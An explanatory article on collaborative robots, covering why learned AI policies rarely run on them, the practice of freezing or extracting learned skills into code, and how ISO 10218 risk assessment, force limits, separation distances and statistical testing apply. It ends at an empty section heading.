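# Why collaborative robots rarely run learned AI policies, and the practice of learning a task and then fixing it in code

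## Cobots, learned policies and what it means to freeze one

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm that shares its workspace with people, without the fence that surrounds a conventional industrial robot. Factories use cobots to load machine tools, drive screws, stack boxes, apply glue and fit parts together. In safety standards, "collaborative" describes the application rather than the arm, because the same arm may be harmless holding a block of foam and dangerous holding a blade. Most cobots run motions that an engineer has taught or programmed. A few run a policy learned from data, and some manufacturers use learning to work out a task but convert the result into a fixed form before production starts.

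The word "cobot" dates from the mid-1990s. In 1995 two mechanical engineers at Northwestern University, J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, began a project with money from the General Motors Foundation. According to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016), they watched workers at a pickup truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, guide dashboards and heating units into cabs on a moving line. They set out to build a machine that would steer such a load while the worker kept hold of it. They called it a "programmable constraint machine" until a postdoctoral fellow, Brent Gillespie, won $50 for suggesting the friendlier name "cobot".

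Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, described a machine with no motor to drive it. The simplest version was a single free-rolling wheel under a handle. A person pushed the handle, a sensor measured the push, and a motor only steered the wheel. In open space, the computer turned the wheel to follow the push, so the handle moved freely. At a boundary set in software, the computer kept the wheel parallel to the boundary, and the handle slid along it as if along a wall. Faulty software could guide a load badly, but it could not set the machine in motion, because the push always came from the worker.

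The arms now called cobots do not have that guarantee. In December 2008 the Danish company Universal Robots delivered a UR5, an arm with a motor in every joint, to Linatex, a Danish supplier of technical plastics and rubber. According to the company's own account, *UR Celebrates 10 year anniversary of selling the first cobot*, Linatex ran the arm beside its staff without a cage and programmed it with no previous experience. Whether it was the first cobot sold depends on the definition, because Colgate and Peshkin had built a company, Cobotics, around their own machines. Once the arm supplies the force, the software's commands matter much more, and people have to be protected by limits on force, speed and distance and by an assessment of the whole application.

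### Programming a cobot

Programming usually begins with a person moving the arm by hand. Universal Robots' *Freedrive* page describes a mode that releases the brakes so a person can pull the arm into position. The engineer saves that position as a waypoint, repeats this for each further position, and chooses how the arm should travel between them. Universal Robots' *e-Series Software Handbook* (2025) describes the other usual parts of a program: branches that depend on a sensor, movements that end when the tool touches something, and a force mode in which the arm presses along an axis with a set force while its position adjusts.

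Putting a peg in a hole shows how far such a program can go. The arm, the peg and the hole never line up perfectly, and if the part sits a millimetre off in its fixture, the peg may land on the rim. Robotiq's *Force Copilot Instruction Manual* (2019), which covers add-on software for Universal Robots arms, describes a spiral search for the hole. On the default settings, the arm approaches at 5 mm per second. When the force on the tool reaches 10 newtons (roughly the weight of a litre of water), the program treats this as contact and moves the peg over the surface in a spiral, each turn 0.7 mm further out than the last. If the force drops by 3 newtons, the program assumes the tip has reached the hole and pushes the peg straight in until the force reaches 10 newtons again. If the spiral grows to a radius of 5 mm without that drop, the program halts, unless the engineer has written some other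 response. That allows about seven turns and 11 cm of travel, which takes a little over 20 seconds if the arm keeps to 5 mm per second throughout. The robot maker ABB sells a comparable option, which, according to its *Revolutionary New World of Automated Assembly*, lets the robot "automatically search for the correct location".

So a fixed program can still respond to what it senses. The spiral search takes a different path every time, depending on where the hole is. The program is fixed because an engineer chose every step, branch and threshold before production started, including what happens when the search fails.

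A camera can supply the position that a person would otherwise teach. Universal Robots recommends a "variable waypoint" for this. The camera system writes six numbers into a variable, three for position and three for orientation, and the arm goes there. The camera system may well contain a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that a computer has fitted to examples, in this case pictures of parts with their positions marked. With this kind of learned perception, the network locates the part, and the fixed program still determines how the arm moves.

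Learned perception is far more common in factories than learned action, partly because only six numbers pass from the camera to the program. An engineer can have the program check them before the arm acts on them and reject any position outside the tray. A wrong position inside the tray will pass that check, but the insertion routine's force thresholds still apply when the peg comes down there.

### Learned action

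A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A learned policy is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motion commands many times a second. It can be written as a = π_θ(o), where o is the observation, a is the action and θ stands for the network's weights. Training means finding values of θ that work. For the peg, o might consist of a camera image, the forces at the wrist and the joint angles, and a might be a small movement of the tool. The network need not contain separate "contact" and "search" steps with their own thresholds.

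Imitation learning finds the parameters θ from a person's demonstrations. The person guides the arm through the insertion, perhaps a hundred times, while a computer records each observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ the person took. An algorithm then adjusts θ to bring the network's outputs close to the recorded actions, for instance by minimising the sum of ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖² over all the recorded pairs.

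Training a policy from demonstrations differs from ordinary hand guiding, although both start with a person moving the arm by hand. Robotiq's software can record a guided path and play it back, at a different speed or from a shifted starting point if the engineer wishes. A policy trained on a hundred paths computes a new motion for each observation, which may look unlike any of the hundred. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) cites an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because it had a different grip and structure. An assessor who had approved the demonstrated motion might have had to repeat the assessment for the robot's motion.

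Imitation has another weakness. A skilled demonstrator seldom jams the peg, so the recordings contain few examples of how to free one. A small error moves the arm slightly outside the recorded examples, where another error is more likely. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers, it spends an average of about εT²/2 steps of a T-step task off course. With one mistake per thousand steps and a 200-step insertion, that is nearly 20 steps.

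DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is a training method that adds the missing recoveries to the data. Engineers run the half-trained policy, a person provides the right actions for the situations it reached, and the engineers add these corrections to the data, retrain the network and repeat. In the original method, the person labels every situation the policy reached, but on a real arm it is often more practical for the person to take over when an attempt starts to fail. If the retrained policy recovers within k steps of a mistake, the expected time off course falls to about εkT. For the same insertion with a k of 5, that is one step, down from nearly 20.

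Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, although engineers often combine the two. The engineer writes a reward, say a point when the peg reaches full depth and a deduction for excessive force, and an algorithm adjusts θ over many attempts to raise the policy's expected total reward. The attempts have to include bad actions as well as good ones. Eder and colleagues point out that a robot may therefore violate safety requirements while it learns, which they consider intolerable with a person close by. Partly for this reason, much of the training takes place in simulation. Reinforcement learning can also produce techniques that nobody demonstrated, such as tilting the peg and dragging its edge across the surface until it catches in the hole.

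A policy trained in any of these ways typically serves one task on one kind of machine. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is meant to be more general. It is a large network, pretrained on data from many tasks, that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the peg in the left hole") and outputs robot motions. Engineers hope to adapt it to a particular job with less new data than training a policy from scratch would require.

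*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) treats VLA models as one class of "robotic foundation models" and places these in a five-level hierarchy of control methods. The lowest level is predefined motions, followed by reactive programs with adjustable parameters, specialised solutions that involve learning, and foundation models. The highest level is a generalist that would take on a new task from an instruction or a demonstration alone. The spiral search is a reactive program, and a policy trained only on pegs is a specialised solution.

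The survey, by researchers at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, also scored 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model helped with the scoring, and the researchers validated its results against expert judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. The criteria also cover matters such as safety, response time and the cost of integration, so the scores don't measure how well a model inserts a peg. But a factory has to settle those matters before it can use a model.

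### Three degrees of freezing

A manufacturer that says its cobot inserts a part "with AI" could mean any of three different kinds of machine, even if learning controls the arm and not just the camera.

Learning may continue during production. In the peg task, an algorithm would keep adjusting the policy's weights after each batch of insertions, using every jam as a new example. The robot might adapt to worn tools or slightly undersized holes without anyone's attention. It might also get worse, and the policy running on Friday would no longer be the one an engineer tested on Monday. Eder and colleagues saw a conflict with the usual method of assessment, which requires the hardware, software and task to be finished before the robot goes to work.

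Freezing means ending all learning before deployment. In its weakest form, the neural network still runs but its weights θ stay constant, so the policy π_θ is the same function every day. Engineers can test it, give it a version number and restore it if somebody changes it by accident. The robot's motion can still vary, however. A scratched peg or a new lamp over the bench changes the observation, and the network returns some action for it whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Some policies also draw random numbers as they compute, so even an identical image can lead to a different movement. A VLA model also takes a written instruction as input. Editing that instruction can set the arm to a different task without changing the weights, so a manufacturer that wants the tested behaviour has to fix the instruction as well.

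The strongest form of freezing replaces the network with an extracted program, which can be readable code, a decision tree or a state machine (a list of steps with a condition for moving from each to the next). Suppose that reinforcement learning has found the tilt-and-drag technique. An engineer studies recordings of it and writes down a sequence: tilt the peg by ten degrees, lower it until the force reaches 8 newtons, drag it until the sideways force rises, straighten it, push. The numbers are invented, but a real program would look similar, and the production robot would contain no network for the insertion. A more modest version uses a learning algorithm to tune the speed, forces and spacing of an ordinary spiral search. Only the search routine, with its improved values, is then installed in the factory.

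An assessor can read either program line by line, which nobody can usefully do with a network's weights. But the program contains only what the engineer noticed and wrote down. If the network had also learned small corrections for a peg that slips in the gripper, and nobody spotted them in the recordings, the program won't include them. When a peg slips, the robot will search as far as the program's limits allow, then stop and wait for a person.

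A single workstation can mix these forms. A vision network with frozen weights may locate the hole while an extracted program fills it. Engineers can then inspect the motion, but little or none of the perception.

"Hard-coding after learning" reasonably describes the practice of extracting a program, but it is not an established technical term. Researchers work on parts of the practice under headings such as policy distillation and program synthesis, and an engineer who copies tuned parameters into a robot program may have no name for it.

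Kube and colleagues propose a hierarchy that runs in the opposite direction. Its top level requires robust online adaptation, among other capabilities, and freezing rules out adaptation by further training. This raises the question of why learned action remains so rare on cobots in production when the research has grown so quickly. It also raises the question of what a manufacturer gains in testing and approval by freezing a learned skill, and how much of the original reason for using learning it gives up.

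## How a robot is approved to work beside people

Approval for work beside people covers the whole application, not just the arm. The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself and applies mainly to its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the finished installation and applies to the integrator, the company that combines an arm, a gripper and a workbench into a working machine.

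In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) explains the vocabulary of the current edition, whose working group she chaired. A "robot application" consists of the robot's tool, its intended use, the task program and the workpieces. It becomes a "robot cell" once safeguards protect people from it, with or without a fence.

The integrator assesses the robot cell, keeps the evidence and, in the European Union, normally signs the declaration that the machine meets the law. Usually no public authority inspects the cell before it starts work, though some customers pay an independent laboratory to check it.

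### From the layout to the user manual

In another version of the peg-insertion job, a worker at the same bench fills the tray of pegs. The integrator first describes the application: the arm, the gripper, the peg's weight and shape, the fixture, the program, and where the worker stands or reaches. The description also covers occasional work, such as clearing a jam or cleaning the gripper.

The integrator then lists the hazards. The gripper could press a hand against the fixture. The arm could hit the worker's chest on its way back to the tray, or a burr on the peg could cut someone. The worker may also reach in to straighten a peg while the arm is moving. According to *Be on guard for cobot safety* (Robinson, 2023), the assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the integrator cannot dismiss that last case by forbidding it in the manual. The assessment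 follows the method in ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery.

The integrator then estimates how severe the injury from each hazard could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends on how often a person comes near, how often the dangerous event occurs and whether the person could get out of the way. A pinch point that the worker's hand passes 500 times a shift needs more attention than one that only a technician reaches, twice a year, with the power off.

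The integrator chooses protective measures in a set order of preference. The first choice is to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by rounding the gripper's edges or leaving a gap too wide to trap a hand. Safeguards come next, such as a speed limit or a scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches. Warnings and training deal only with the risk that remains. The integrator then repeats the risk estimate, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. A padded gripper, for example, may hold the peg less firmly and drop it.

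Validation means checking the finished cell against all this. The integrator triggers each stop, measures how far the arm travels before stopping and, where the design permits contact, measures the contact forces. The results go into the technical file. The end user receives what Part 2 calls "information for use". Nelson Shea describes this as including a manual for the whole cell, with its intended use, limits of motion, instructions for installation and first use, and training recommendations.

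The robot's manufacturer supplies the arm's safety functions and the instructions for using them, but it cannot do the integrator's assessment because it doesn't know about the peg, the bench or the worker. Many factories buy the parts and build the cell themselves, and Nelson Shea warns that they may wrongly believe Part 2 does not apply to them. Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, so these factories take on the integrator's duties. They also have to reconsider the assessment when they change the gripper, the part or the program.

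### The 2025 editions

ISO published new versions of both parts in February 2025, replacing those of 2011. Nelson Shea thinks the biggest change is clarity, because requirements that a careful reader previously had to infer are now explicit. For instance, the old Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20. She expected the 2011 version to lapse in spring 2027 and thought every robot manufacturer had gaps to close before then.

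The revision also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification that first set out in detail how robots and people could share a workspace. The specification's limits on contact force and pressure moved unchanged into Annex M of Part 2, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They connect the new principle that only an application can be collaborative with the danger that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may not protect themselves adequately from it.

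IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists three types of collaboration in the new edition. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before anyone can touch it, and power and force limiting allows only mild contact. The 2011 edition had a fourth type, in which the robot stopped while a person was in the shared space.

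In the United States the same text appears as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A3, the automation industry's trade association, describes the standard's first two parts as the national adoption of ISO 10218. A third part adds requirements for the users of robot cells. According to The Robot Report (2025), Parts 1 and 2 were approved on 21 August 2025, and the complete 403-page document was released on 29 October.

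European recognition took longer. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the EU's official list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows a standard on this list, its machine is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers. The list expires on 20 January 2027, when a new machinery regulation replaces the directive it is based on.

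The revision's published scope and summaries do not appear to address artificial intelligence. ISO (2025) lists many uses that Part 2 does not cover, including medical robots, but does not mention AI or machine learning. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists cybersecurity, but not AI, among the main changes to Part 1. An integrator with a learned policy therefore starts from the general requirements for an application and its task program.

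More specific work has begun on humanoid robots. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026) quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, on a new ISO working group for humanoid data sets. She expects the group to discuss what data would make AI-based humanoids safe and reliable. She also says ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO 10218 would be due for review by 2030.

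### Limiting the force of a contact

Power and force limiting starts from the maximum force and pressure that each part of a person's body should bear. Pressure matters most for edges and tools, and force matters most for broad surfaces such as a padded robot arm. The integrator has to turn these limits into something the robot can control, usually a maximum speed.

Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. After they touch, the robot slows down, the body part speeds up and the spring shortens. The force peaks when the two masses reach a common speed, which conservation of momentum puts at m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). By then the pair has lost kinetic energy equal to

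ΔK = ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The lost energy has gone into the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/2k, so setting ½μv² equal to F_max²/2k gives the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max/√(μk).

This limit is the same whether the hand then bounces off or moves with the gripper, because the force has already peaked. Zanella and colleagues point out that the original derivation assumed no rebound, and that the result doesn't need that assumption.

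*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the human body. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, while the chest has values of 40 kg and 25 N/mm. Both have a force limit of 140 N for sustained contact. The specification allows at least twice that force, or 280 N, for contact shorter than half a second.

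The specification defines a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and 2 kg of gripper and peg has an effective mass of 12 kg. If it hits a free hand, μ is 12 × 0.6/12.6, or 0.57 kg, and the permitted speed is 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), about 1.35 m/s. For a free chest, μ is 9.23 kg and the permitted speed is about 0.58 m/s. The chest is softer than the hand, but it is too heavy to move quickly out of the way. Doubling the robot's effective mass to 24 kg would lower the permitted speed from about 1.35 to 1.34 m/s for the hand and from about 0.58 to 0.46 m/s for the chest.

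A hand caught between the gripper and the fixture cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the hand's mass as infinite. This makes the reduced mass μ equal to the robot's full 12 kg.

| Contact with a 12 kg robot | Reduced mass μ | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.57 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Free chest | 9.23 kg | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Trapped hand, short-contact limit | 12 kg | 280 N | 0.30 m/s |
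| Trapped hand, sustained-contact limit | 12 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) finds that the specification's definitions conflict, which is why there are two figures for a trapped hand. Under one definition, a contact is "transient" only if the body part can recoil, so the lower force limit applies to a trapped hand from the start. Under the other, the first phase of any contact is transient, even if the hand is trapped, and the higher limit applies until that phase ends. An integrator who chooses the second reading may run the arm twice as fast past the same fixture.

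*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses the more generous reading, which allows 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N afterwards. It gives permitted speeds of 0.26 m/s for the UR10e and 0.32 m/s for the KUKA iiwa, two common arms. Both speeds are close to the 0.30 m/s figure for a trapped hand and far below the 1.35 m/s for a free hand. In a job such as peg insertion, where the arm repeatedly brings a part down onto a fixture, the risk of trapping a hand is likely to determine how fast the arm can move.

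*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule in the final draft of Part 2, under which any contact below 0.25 m/s in a reduced-speed mode counts as safe. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which on the stricter reading allows only 0.15 m/s for a trapped hand. In IBF Solutions' extract from the published standard, 0.25 m/s is only the maximum for a reduced-speed function, and the integrator may set a lower limit. A sharp tool would be a reason to lower almost any limit.

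The values for each body part are less certain than a table of them suggests. According to Zanella and colleagues, the pain thresholds come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The specification's drafters later added a multiplier to allow for short impacts. They acknowledge in the specification that its experimental basis is narrow and expect it to be revised. Robinson also cites Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which observed that the criteria for acceptable collisions take no account of how often someone is hit. Frequency matters because a person who can tolerate a bump once a month may not tolerate 40 a day.

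The rule for the robot's mass is also rough. The mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. An outstretched arm pushing along its own length feels heavier than the same arm swinging sideways. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the half-the-mass rule often slows the robot more than necessary, but that in some postures it underestimates the mass and allows too much speed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm react to a push as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster. But if the speed limit relies on this effect, the controller becomes part of the protection and must be as dependable as the rest of it.

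The integrator therefore measures contacts on the real cell, picking points on the programmed path where contact is likely or would do the most harm, such as the gap above the fixture or the place where the robot's elbow passes the worker's shoulder. At each point, the integrator sets up a device with a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part at risk, runs the program at production speed and records the force over time. The initial peak has to stay below the short-contact limit, and the later force below the sustained-contact limit. If either is too high, the integrator can slow the robot on that stretch, add padding or move the fixture, and then measure again.

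A few measurements can represent thousands of cycles because the robot repeats its path. Even the spiral search, which differs each time, stays within 5 mm of a known point and runs at a set speed. If a learned policy computes a new path in every cycle, the integrator has no short list of places to test.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring avoids the question of pain by stopping the arm before anyone reaches it. A scanner or camera tracks the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must stop if that distance falls below a protective minimum. ISO/TS 15066 builds this minimum from six terms:

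S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (T_r) and the robot brakes (T_s). The second is how far the robot moves, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake, and B is its braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a part of the body can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects the person. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

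If the system doesn't measure how fast people move, the integrator assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and a robot arm moving at 1 m/s needs another 0.3 seconds to stop, braking at a constant rate. The scanner sits near the floor and detects legs, so the integrator allows 0.85 m for a person's arm reaching ahead of their legs. Apart from the walking speed, these figures are illustrative. The second column shows the same cell with the robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s and a braking time of 0.1 seconds.

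| Term | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Intrusion distance | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Protective distance | 1.86 m | 1.33 m |

Cutting the arm's speed by three quarters shortens the distance by less than a third, because most of that distance comes from the person and the sensor. The method suits a cell that people walk past or visit occasionally. It would keep the robot stopped while our worker fills the tray at the bench, less than a metre away.

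Power and force limiting has the opposite drawback. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that most versions are designed as if contact were always possible, so they keep the robot slow even when the nearest person is far away. Some researchers therefore switch between the two methods according to distance. The arm runs fast when the area is empty and slows to a contact-safe speed as someone approaches. The integrator must then validate both methods and the switch between them.

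### Safety functions and the task program

Both methods depend on equipment that enforces the limits. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the emergency stop, the monitored speed limit, or the stop that a scanner triggers. A separate standard, ISO 13849, grades the reliability of these functions in Performance Levels from a to e. Performance Level d, or PL d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, but it can injure someone only if the function is needed before anyone discovers the fault.

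Few components can meet such a figure alone, so designers usually rely on redundancy. In a typical monitored speed limit, two sensors measure each joint and two processors calculate the speed independently. If either result exceeds the limit, or if the two results disagree, the system cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. ISO 13849 uses the term Category 3 for designs in which no single fault disables the safety function.

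The 2011 standards required PL d with Category 3, or an equivalent grade from another standard, for all safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition has largely dropped this rule. Part 2 now sets a default level for each safety function, such as PL d for the protective stop and the reduced-speed limit, and the lower PL c for the emergency stop. An integrator may use a different level, but must then do a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. Part 1 also introduces a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, for which PL b is usually enough.

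These grades don't apply to the program that does the task. When the peg program detects 10 newtons and begins its spiral, it relies on an ordinary sensor reading and ordinary software, with no second channel to catch a mistake. That threshold protects the peg, while the safety functions that protect the worker run separately and can override the program. If an engineer types 500 mm per second instead of 5, the program will command the higher speed, and the monitored limit will stop the arm.

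This separation lets an ordinary factory engineer write robot programs without proving each line to PL d. It would also let a learned policy command the arm under the same safety functions and limits. But the safety functions monitor and enforce a limit of 0.3 m/s in the same way whether the gripper holds a rounded peg or a screwdriver, and whether it is crossing open space or closing on a fixture. Their redundant processors will reliably enforce even a badly chosen limit. The integrator chose that limit for a particular tool, workpiece and path, and the task program determines the path.

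## Why a learned policy is hard to approve

When a robot works behind a fence, an assessor mainly has to show that the fence keeps people out, and what the robot does inside hardly matters. Without the fence, the assessor has to examine the robot's task. Eder and colleagues asked in 2014 how anyone could do that if the robot learned the task on the factory floor.

Eder and colleagues were writing while ISO was still preparing ISO/TS 15066. The forthcoming guidance required a finished task and assumed that experts could predict every hazardous condition beforehand and guard against it. When a robot is taught "on the fly", however, the experts assess the cell before the worker chooses a task, defines it and trains the robot to do it. If the worker demonstrates how to fit a longer peg, for example, the gripper stops higher above the fixture. The worker whom the assessment was meant to protect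 has then created a gap that nobody has measured. Eder and colleagues concluded that each newly learned task needs its own safety assurance, as does the learning process, and that some of this work may have to be done at run time.

Approving the worker's demonstration would not solve the problem, because the robot's motion may differ from it, as in the pendulum experiment. Eder and colleagues expect the two motions to differ more when the robot is physically less like its teacher. A new motion can change the robot's speed and posture, and therefore the force on anyone in the way.

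This argument is weaker against a policy that engineers train in a laboratory and then freeze, because the training is over and the hardware, software and written instruction are all final before the integrator begins the assessment. But the integrator also needs to know where the arm will go, which is largely clear from a finished peg program but not from a finished set of weights.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

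People who call learned robots unpredictable may mean random outputs, sensitivity to small changes, unfamiliar situations or continued learning. Freezing the weights stops only the continued learning.

If half the demonstrators steered the peg to the left of a clamp and half to the right, a network trained to match the average action might steer it into the clamp. Many recent policies avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them into one plausible movement. An engineer can make such a policy repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but on a real arm the camera images still differ slightly from one cycle to the next.

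Slight differences in a network's input can matter. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the outputs of AI systems often seem probabilistic even though the models are deterministic. One reason is that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can greatly change a network's output. The best-known examples come from attackers who calculate the change deliberately, but sensor noise or a hardware fault may also shift the output. If a spiral search works with the hole 2 mm to the left and 2 mm to the right, an engineer can explain why it should work in between, but the same two successful tests of a network are weaker evidence that it will.

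Distribution shift occurs when a network meets situations unlike those it was trained on. TR 5469 mentions changes of season, different lighting and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. It also describes a case in which the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, if a network has learned how close a person may come to a machine, and someone then runs the machine faster, the safe distance grows but the distance readings look no different.

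The testing company Intertek warns that if a system keeps learning after deployment, its original validation may not remain valid for the life of the equipment. Freezing the weights prevents this, at least until the manufacturer issues an update, but the lighting, the wear on the fixture and the noise in the camera can still change.

### What a failed camera does to a frozen policy

A camera fault is a severe but ordinary kind of distribution shift. A worker's hand may cover the lens, or a communication fault may freeze the last image while the arm keeps moving. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T, behaved in such cases, without changing the models' weights.

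Each model controlled a simulated arm with one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist. The researchers replaced one camera's images with black frames or with a single repeated image. They call the second fault "freezing", which is unrelated to freezing a policy's weights. The fault began at the start of an attempt or after the gripper had closed. They also compared policies that received readings of the arm's position and gripper with policies that did not.

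The table gives the results for π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start and the model still received the arm's position. Each column covers 150 simulated attempts.

| Measure | Cameras working | Wrist image black | Wrist image stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Time steps with contact outside the task | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Attempts that moved another object over 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
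| Attempts with over 100 N for a quarter of a second | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Attempts that exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Both faults ruined the task, but the stuck image was far more dangerous. GR00T showed a similar difference, exceeding a joint speed limit in 3.3% of attempts with a black wrist image and 82.0% with a stuck one. For the first second after the wrist image stuck, both models moved the arm in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera, but between about 2.5 and 4 seconds, the direction was almost unrelated to the correct one.

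Suh and colleagues then ran π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded ten times with working cameras, nine times with a black scene image, five times with a frozen scene image and never with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with the black image, the arm touched something it should not have, which an integrator who counted only completed tasks would have missed.

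Training on black images raised π0.5's success rate with a stuck scene image from 2.7% to 53.0%, but the benefits were uneven. In one version without arm-position readings, training with a black wrist image made excessive joint speeds less frequent when the wrist image was stuck, but contact outside the task rose from 5.9% to 10.0% of time steps.

These figures don't predict injury rates. The forces come from a simulator and from contact with objects rather than people, and the researchers trained only one copy of each main policy. In simulation, a stuck image consistently pushed the joints closer to their limits, but on the real arm it did not do so consistently. A conventional check on the age of each image could catch many stuck cameras before the policy acted on their images. But the engineer has to anticipate that fault, and the check will not detect a new lamp or an unfamiliar part.

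### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a company tried to show, purely by running a learned policy, that it met the PL d figure of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a policy with exactly the maximum rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

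e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20/λ ≈ 3.0/0.000001 = 3 million hours.

Three million hours is about 340 robot-years of continuous running. A hundred robots would need to run for nearly three and a half years without a dangerous failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If the engineers retrained the policy in response, they could count the old hours toward the new one only if they showed that the change did not matter.

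Research trials are far smaller. With working cameras, π0.5 succeeded in ten out of ten attempts. At the same confidence level, that result rules out only failure rates above about 26% per attempt.

Designers of conventional safety functions calculate the failure rate instead of running 3-million-hour tests. They base the calculation on component records, how the two channels are arranged and the share of faults that built-in checks detect. Software does not wear out, so designers control its errors by writing down each requirement, tracing it to code and testing that code.

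TR 5469 explains why this method doesn't apply to a trained network. The training data largely replace a written specification, so there are no separate requirements to trace. If engineers add recordings that teach the policy to slow down near the fixture, they cannot isolate the effect of those recordings inside the network, and the new data may make the policy worse at something it previously did well. Tests based on the structure of the code are also less useful, because that structure no longer corresponds to the parts of the problem.

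Redundancy is also less helpful for a learned policy, because two networks trained on the same recordings may well make the same mistake with the same unfamiliar peg. By contrast, two processors that calculate a joint's speed are unlikely to break in the same way at the same moment. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware to reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but the designer still has to show that the networks fail independently.

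### Omron's case against AI in safety functions

Omron, which sells both cobots and safety equipment, argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* that nobody can assess AI as a safety function, because the assessment requires a deterministic system.

One way to detect faults is to compare the outputs of two channels. If an AI system's outputs vary at random, the channels can disagree even when both are working, so the comparison cannot distinguish a healthy system from a broken one. Inspecting the network does not help much, because faults in its hidden layers are hard to find.

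This part of the argument is too broad. TR 5469 notes that many AI systems are deterministic after training. Two copies of a frozen network with fixed random numbers can give matching outputs, so comparing them would reveal a broken processor, though not a wrong answer that both copies gave.

Omron's stronger argument is that functional safety assumes a component's failure rate stays constant during its normal working life, while an AI system's error rate depends on how closely its current inputs resemble its training data. The error rate can therefore rise when the factory changes, even if no component has aged. Omron calls good test results "only a single sample at one point in time". This argument also weakens the 3-million-hour calculation, which assumed a constant rate. TR 5469 similarly states that statistical limits on an AI system's errors hold only if the test data are sufficiently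 similar to the data in production.

Omron concludes that AI belongs only in parts of the robot that are not responsible for safety. Its paper reports no measurements. Omron is a manufacturer with a commercial interest in the question, and one of the paper's two authors markets its safety products. NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots, has an equally clear commercial interest and takes a different view. When it launched a robot safety system in June 2026, it promoted AI perception as part of functional safety.

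### What the standards bodies have written

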